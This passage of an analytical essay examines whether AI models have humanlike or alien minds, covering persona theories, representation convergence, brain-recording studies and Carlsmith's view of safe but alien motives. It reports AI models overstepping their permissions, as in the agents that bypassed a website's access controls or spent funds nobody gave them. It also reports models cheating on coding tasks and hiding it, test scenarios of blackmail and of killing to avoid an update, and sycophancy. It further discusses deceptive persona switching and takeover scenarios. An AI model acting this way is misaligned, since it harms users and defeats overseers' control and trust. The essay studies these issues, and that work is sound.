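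That explanation is plausible for miscounted letters, but it is risky. If humanlike behaviour supports the theory and unhumanlike behaviour only shows that the model was a poor author, it is hard to see what could count against the theory. Marks and colleagues do say that text serving a purpose other than portraying the character would count against it, as when a novelist hides coded messages in the dialogue. But showing that a language model does this would require knowing what its text was for.

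They leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains, and in particular whether anything else in the system has goals. At one end of their range of possibilities is the masked shoggoth, a model with inscrutable goals of its own that plays the Assistant only as long as doing so serves those goals. At the other end, the model is like a computer's operating system or a simulation engine. It has no goals, and any goals the system pursues are the Assistant's.

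They place a "router" between these, which is a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to run. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics but otherwise to be well informed. It might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. Neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the event and Alice isn't asked, but the system as a whole deceives the user. A router could also pursue other goals, such as keeping users engaged by switching personas until one holds their interest. Even a perfect understanding of every character might not let you predict this switching.

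The available experiments give stronger evidence against the extreme views than for any one of the views in between. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model continued the text as though it were part of a computer file, as a purely pre-trained model might, and neither wrote a poem nor revealed a hidden purpose. This is some evidence against a shoggoth with steady goals of its own. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip. Heads meant that Claude would get a task it likes, and tails meant one it dislikes, planning a mass poisoning. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the pre-trained version stayed close to even over many variants. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected text in the user's voice, which wouldn't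 happen with a pure predictor. This could mean that the model itself has acquired goals, or only that one character's traits leak into the rest of the text.

The result also counts against the shoggoth drawing, because post-training had changed how the model behaved even when it wasn't playing the Assistant. Marks and colleagues expect further changes as developers scale up post-training. Goal-directed behaviour doesn't need a persona, since networks that start with no human data have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone. Marks and colleagues didn't find their theory any less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they are unsure whether that will last.

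### Six cases and two readings

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think the masks already slip. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they list six kinds of misbehaviour:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and tried blackmail in tests.
- In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models showed a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update.
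- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tasks, and one user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again less visibly.
- Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, produced antisemitic abuse and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Several chatbots encouraged users' delusions, in some cases with tragic results.

Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases look just like what one would expect if AIs had "alien drives" that produce helpful behavior in ordinary conditions but different behavior in others.

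Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that every item on the list is distinctly human. Hitler was a real person, after all. They add that the behaviour is rare, and that Yudkowsky and Soares protect their theory from evidence by treating good behaviour as role-play. You could say the same of a colleague who brings cookies to the office. She might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence nobody should think so. (The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and their essay begins by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world.)

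They are right that the list doesn't favour alien drives. Evidence supports one theory over another only if it is more likely under the first, and blackmail, cheating, bigotry and flattery are at least as likely in a system that learned from human beings. But that doesn't show the drives are human. A model might flatter because it has picked up the character of a flatterer, or because, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, training left it with a drive towards some odd feature of replies that users reward, such as an upbeat rhythm. These two models could write the same flattering message but behave very differently in a new situation.

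The cookie analogy has a related weakness. We trust a colleague's generosity partly because we know a lot about how people work, and the dispute is about whether that knowledge carries over to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares also have some better examples, which Barnett and colleagues don't discuss. Conversations between two models can drift into strange gibberish, and GPT-5 has written tortured prose that other models rate as excellent. They also cite a model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. It's harder to find a human original for these, though a defender of personas could again attribute some of them to a poor author.

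One reader of the exchange thought the argument about alien preferences was a red herring, since a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous. That is true, but whether an AI's preferences are alien still matters a great deal for predicting what it will do.

### What would tell them apart?

If a persona causes some misbehaviour, the misbehaviour should appear alongside other traits of that sort of person. That link should weaken when developers change what the act implies about character, as it did when Anthropic asked for the cheating. The internal features involved should also be ones the model uses for people in its pre-training text. If an alien drive is the cause, the misbehaviour should follow whatever training rewarded, across different personas and framings, even where no plausible character would act that way, and the internal features involved might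 be new. The results of the coding-cheat experiments fit the first two predictions of the persona explanation, and those of the GPT-4o study fit the third, but in both cases researchers had deliberately trained the model on narrow examples of bad behaviour.

The agent incidents that OpenAI published in 2026 occurred during its ordinary training and testing. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports 19 of them by mid-October, most from May or June. One agent got round the access controls on a government website to download data. Another made a payment with funds that its testers had not given it. Each agent's written reasoning raised the question of whether this was ethical, and each went ahead. The second agent reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

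A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of its motives, even when it contains something as human as a doubt followed by an excuse. A model that learned to write from people will sound human when it reasons, whatever drives its actions. Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model treats this text as the Assistant's thoughts or just as a step in a calculation.

There are also signs that reward contributed to the behavior. An automated grader marked some of the responses in the website case as correct. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that graders in earlier training had rewarded cheating they failed to notice, which made more cheating likely. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the two companies partly blamed similar incidents on difficult or even impossible tasks that drove agents to cheat. All this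 would fit a drive to finish the task, acquired from reward, but it would also fit a model that had taken on the character of an ambitious employee who has learned that nobody checks.

The incidents therefore don't settle which reading is correct. Each one shows what an agent did under one set of instructions, but the tests above need comparisons. For instance, they might check whether the same agent would still overstep if its training had openly permitted shortcuts, or whether it oversteps only on the kinds of task where graders had rewarded it for doing so. The incidents are more informative about the claim that post-training changes only the surface. If Bengio's explanation is right, reinforcement learning changed what these agents do when they meet an obstacle in a hard task, and made them less trustworthy.

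## Can some parts of a mind converge while others differ?

A mind could share our concepts, such as dogs, debts and promises, but reason about them by unfamiliar methods and want something we would find pointless. People on both sides of this dispute often overlook this and treat "humanlike" as one property that an AI either has or lacks. They may disagree less than they seem to, because most of the evidence for convergence is about concepts, while most of the worry about alien minds is about goals.

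### Do networks learn the same concepts?

A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, but you need only a few numbers, such as its temperature and density, to predict how hard it will push on a piston. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls summaries like these natural abstractions. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world contains many of them, and that a wide range of minds will learn the same ones, because the details these summaries leave out have almost no effect on anything far away. If trees are a natural abstraction, an AI that has to predict the world should end up with something close to our concept of a tree.

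In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, and offered measurements to support it. The hypothesis is that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when one network handles only images and the other only text. They suggested that all these networks are approaching a single statistical model of the reality behind the images and text.

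The raw numbers inside two networks don't match, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each network treats as similar. Take a dog, a wolf, a cat, a car and a lorry. A language model reads a caption for each, and a vision model processes a photo of each. Suppose that in both networks the wolf's nearest neighbour is the dog, the cat's is also the dog, and the car and the lorry are nearest to each other. But the dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf in the language model and the cat in the vision model. The networks agree on four items out of five, so they score 0.8. Unrelated networks would score 0.25 on average, because each item has four possible neighbours. With n items and the k nearest neighbours of each, the score is

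(1/n) Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

where A(i) and B(i) are the sets of item i's neighbours in the two networks. Distances don't enter into it. The vehicles could be twice as far from the animals in one network as in the other, and the score would still be 0.8.

Huh and colleagues also reported convergence on measures that compare all the distances or similarities between items at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that large networks can score well on these measures by chance. A network that describes each item with more numbers tends to score higher, even against an unrelated network. Deeper networks also have an advantage because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. With more layers, there are more chances for two to match by luck.

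To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times so they no longer went with the right pictures, and recalculated the best match each time. The score that only 5% of shuffles exceeded became the threshold, which they treated as the new zero. For example, if a pair of networks has a raw score of 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.20.

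They then tested 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 captioned images. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one standard global measure and from 0.89 to 0.39 on another. For mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. More capable models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours, but much of their apparent agreement about the overall layout came from their size.

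A follow-up paper, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026), found that this contrast mixed up two differences. The neighbour score is local and ignores distance, whereas the other measures are global and depend on it. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that ignores distance. It is like tying all 1,024 items in each network together with as little string as possible, which takes 1,023 pieces. The score is the fraction of pieces that join the same two items in both networks. After correction, this score also generally rose with the models' ability, and it ranked the 204 pairs in almost the same order as the neighbour score.

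You et al. next required the lengths to match too. Under one version of the rule, a link loses about 60% of its credit if the lengths differ by 10%, and the models kept only 39% of their local score and 35% of their global one. Any stricter rule would lower the scores, but this one also weakened the tendency for better models to be more alike. The networks seem to be similar in which things they represent as related, but much less similar in how closely they relate them.

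This fits Wentworth's hypothesis fairly well, but it doesn't establish that the world itself is responsible for the similarity. The networks learned from text that people wrote and mostly from photos that people took, so they may agree because their data came from humans. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add that we can't determine what a representation is about from similarity alone. If something inside a network responds to dogs, and also to horses in bad light, it could represent dogs or anything that looks like a dog in those conditions. Finding the same pattern in a second network wouldn't show which. They say we would need to find out how the rest of the network uses it.

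### The match with brains

Brain recordings give a more direct test of whether a network's concepts are humanlike. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) used scans of six adults reading 243 sentences. For each language model, he fitted a formula to predict the brain activity from the model's internal activity, then tested it on sentences he had held back. On a scale adjusted for noise in the scans, where 1 is as accurate as the scans allow, the best model scored 0.65 and the weakest 0.23. Networks of similar design that had learned from protein sequences instead of text scored 0.03 or less. The match therefore depends on learning language and not on design alone, although a network that has never seen a sentence is a weak comparison.

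Some evidence suggests that a language model's resemblance to brain recordings matters to how well it works. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models whose training removed much of this resemblance. They did worse on linguistic tests than control models that kept it.

It is less clear whether the match improves as models grow. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-scan studies and concluded that they broadly support convergence, but the studies disagree about the effect of model size. In one, predictions of brain activity kept improving as models got larger. In another, the benefit of size shrank or even reversed when trained models were compared with untrained ones of the same width. Gröger and colleagues found the same kind of problem. A third study got nearly the full match from models trained on 100 million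 words, a realistic amount for a child, and further training on billions of words added little.

This levelling off may occur because the scans mostly capture one part of human thought. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) distinguish formal competence, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language to reason and get things done. They conclude that the brain's language network corresponds best to formal competence.

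*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) supports the idea that some parts of a mind can converge while others differ. Language depends mostly on the left side of the brain in most people. After training on 5 to 13 billion tokens, or pieces of text, a model's activity began to predict activity on the left side better than on the right. The model started to write well-formed prose at the same stage, but its scores on arithmetic and common-sense questions didn't change in the same way during training.

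Language models are the best available models of the human language network, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). Neuroscientists use a test to locate that network in a person, and the same test identifies language units in 18 models. Disabling those units harms a model's language far more than disabling other, randomly chosen units. But the language network is only part of the mind, so a model could share our grammar without sharing whatever makes us plan or care.

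As object-recognition networks have become more accurate, their match to the brain has started to decline. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) measured how well these networks predict the activity of neurons in a visual area of monkeys' brains. The predictions improved with accuracy until the networks reached about 70% on a standard test called ImageNet, when the best of them explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that point, more accurate networks tended to predict the responses less well. A 2023 network that beat people at recognizing objects predicted them no better than one from 2019.

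Vision networks may therefore be growing more like each other and less like us. The two lines of research use different measures, so they don't prove this, but they show that convergence among machines is poor evidence that machines are becoming more like humans.

### The same answer by another route

Linsley and colleagues think that the most accurate networks have found ways of seeing that primates don't use. They asked people to highlight the parts of a picture that helped to identify the object, and compared these with the parts that most affected each network's decision. The most humanlike network accounted for about half of the variation in people's choices. More accurate networks relied more on things like backgrounds and textures, and sometimes on watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the same features as people, those networks also matched monkeys' neurons better.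 Developers can therefore avoid this divergence, but only if they aim for humanlike vision.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that larger language models are also worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. Readers slow down at words they don't expect, and larger models presumably predict some of those words well.

Arithmetic offers a clearer example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Most of us learned at school to add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the answer, while the other worked out its last digit. If the estimate is from 88 to 97, for example, and the last digit has to be 5, only 95 fits. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the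 school method of carrying the 1.

The model had learned from people how to explain addition, but it had to find its own way to add. This counts against Cannell's argument that training on text distils human minds, at least for methods, because the model gave our answers and explanations without using our procedure. It also means we can't rely on a model's own account of how it thinks. Still, the method is not very alien, since people also estimate and often give wrong accounts of their own reasoning.

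### Shared beliefs, different goals

Even a mind with human concepts and methods could have inhuman goals. Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort on any other day. He may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

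Cannell's example of AIXI agents with different rewards shows that beliefs can converge completely while goals differ. If two of these agents have the same evidence, but one is rewarded for more paperclips and the other for fewer, they will fight even though neither is mistaken about the facts. More agreement between their representations couldn't prevent this, because they already agree completely.

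Minds with different long-term aims can still share some intermediate goals. Bostrom points out that an agent with almost any long-term aim has a reason to stay in existence and to stop others from changing that aim, because both make success more likely. An AI whose only long-term aim was to count sand could want to survive, as we do, so that it could keep counting.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom says that it doesn't show which ones would be easy to build. There is some reason to expect a language model's concepts to influence its goals. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared the training of language models with evolution. Natural selection could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. A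 language model learns during pre-training what people mean by honesty and helpfulness, before developers start to shape its behaviour, so its motives may form around these concepts.

An AI might understand honesty perfectly well and not care about it. But because the concept is present early, a humanlike motive is more likely than we would expect from the orthogonality thesis alone. The persona selection model describes one way such a motive could form.

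### How alien can a safe AI be?

Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic soon after writing the essay, nonetheless thinks it quite plausible that AI motives will turn out to be strange. He asks whether that would be fatal, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. They argue that current methods will give AIs a tangle of alien drives, that the world that would best satisfy these drives would be worthless to us, and that a superintelligence could take over and create that world.

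He accepts for the sake of argument that even slightly wrong values would be disastrous in an AI that optimises the long-term future and lets nobody correct it. But such an AI would take control even if its values were perfect, and he doesn't think anyone should try to build one. He would prefer AIs that follow instructions and reject "rogue" actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

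An AI of this kind would reject rogue actions much as an honest person refuses to lie. She won't lie even to avoid telling five lies later, because she isn't trying to minimise the number of lies. She also doesn't need the right view of what the universe should look like in a million years. Carlsmith imagines one AI that treats honesty this way, and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The second AI has an alien motive, but it is dangerous only if the two concepts lead to different behaviour in a situation it actually meets, with catastrophic results. Two people's ideas of honesty also differ in far-fetched cases, and we can often trust them both.

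Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers. Someone can alter a photo of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus, though any person would still see a gorilla. The classifier doesn't see as we do, but it can still be reliable enough on new pictures of cats. Searching for the image it rates most catlike would be a harsher test, because the search would favour images that exploit any flaw in its concept of a cat. He thinks optimising the whole future is like this search, while rejecting rogue actions is more like sorting ordinary pictures.

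The comparison is weaker if the AI itself searches hard. After a talk Carlsmith gave in December 2025, an audience member pointed out that a classifier doesn't search, whereas future AIs may search a great many options and find the cases where learned rules fail. Suppose an AI considers a million money-making plans, of which 100,000 are dangerous, and its rules wrongly allow one dangerous plan in a thousand. That leaves 100 dangerous plans among about 900,000 safe ones, so a random pick would almost certainly be safe. But if those 100 are also the most profitable, an AI that picks the most profitable plan will pick one of them.

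Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason to be scared. His essay discusses a similar problem, in which an AI with a long-term goal finds a harmful plan that its rules don't cover. He notes that this could happen even if the rules were entirely human. He hopes that strong enough rules, along with limits on what the AI can do, would block most such plans. He also says that nobody has yet given a good argument that slightly wrong rules would probably lead to catastrophe, as people have for slightly wrong values.

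Carlsmith's chief reservation is that alien motives are harder to predict in new situations. Developers can safely test an AI only where it has no chance of going rogue successfully, so they have to judge from those tests how it will behave once it has that chance. If they knew that it understood honesty just as we do, they could guess how it would treat an unfamiliar case. Without that knowledge, they depend much more on tests, which an AI could pass by pretending to be well behaved. Carlsmith adds that an AI able to destroy the world would have to be far more reliable than an image classifier. He calls the prospect of alien superintelligence extremely scary, and hopes to rely on strange motives only in AIs of intermediate ability, and only until they have helped find a safer approach.

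He was optimistic partly because of how AIs had behaved up to 2025. When models misbehaved, they were mostly trying to finish a task, to be helpful or harmless, or to act in character, and he knew of no especially worrying case in which one had gone rogue to pursue a really strange goal. The OpenAI incidents of 2026 don't clearly involve strange goals either. But his proposal depends on AIs reliably rejecting rogue actions, and an agent that gets round a website's access controls just to finish its task has still failed to reject one.
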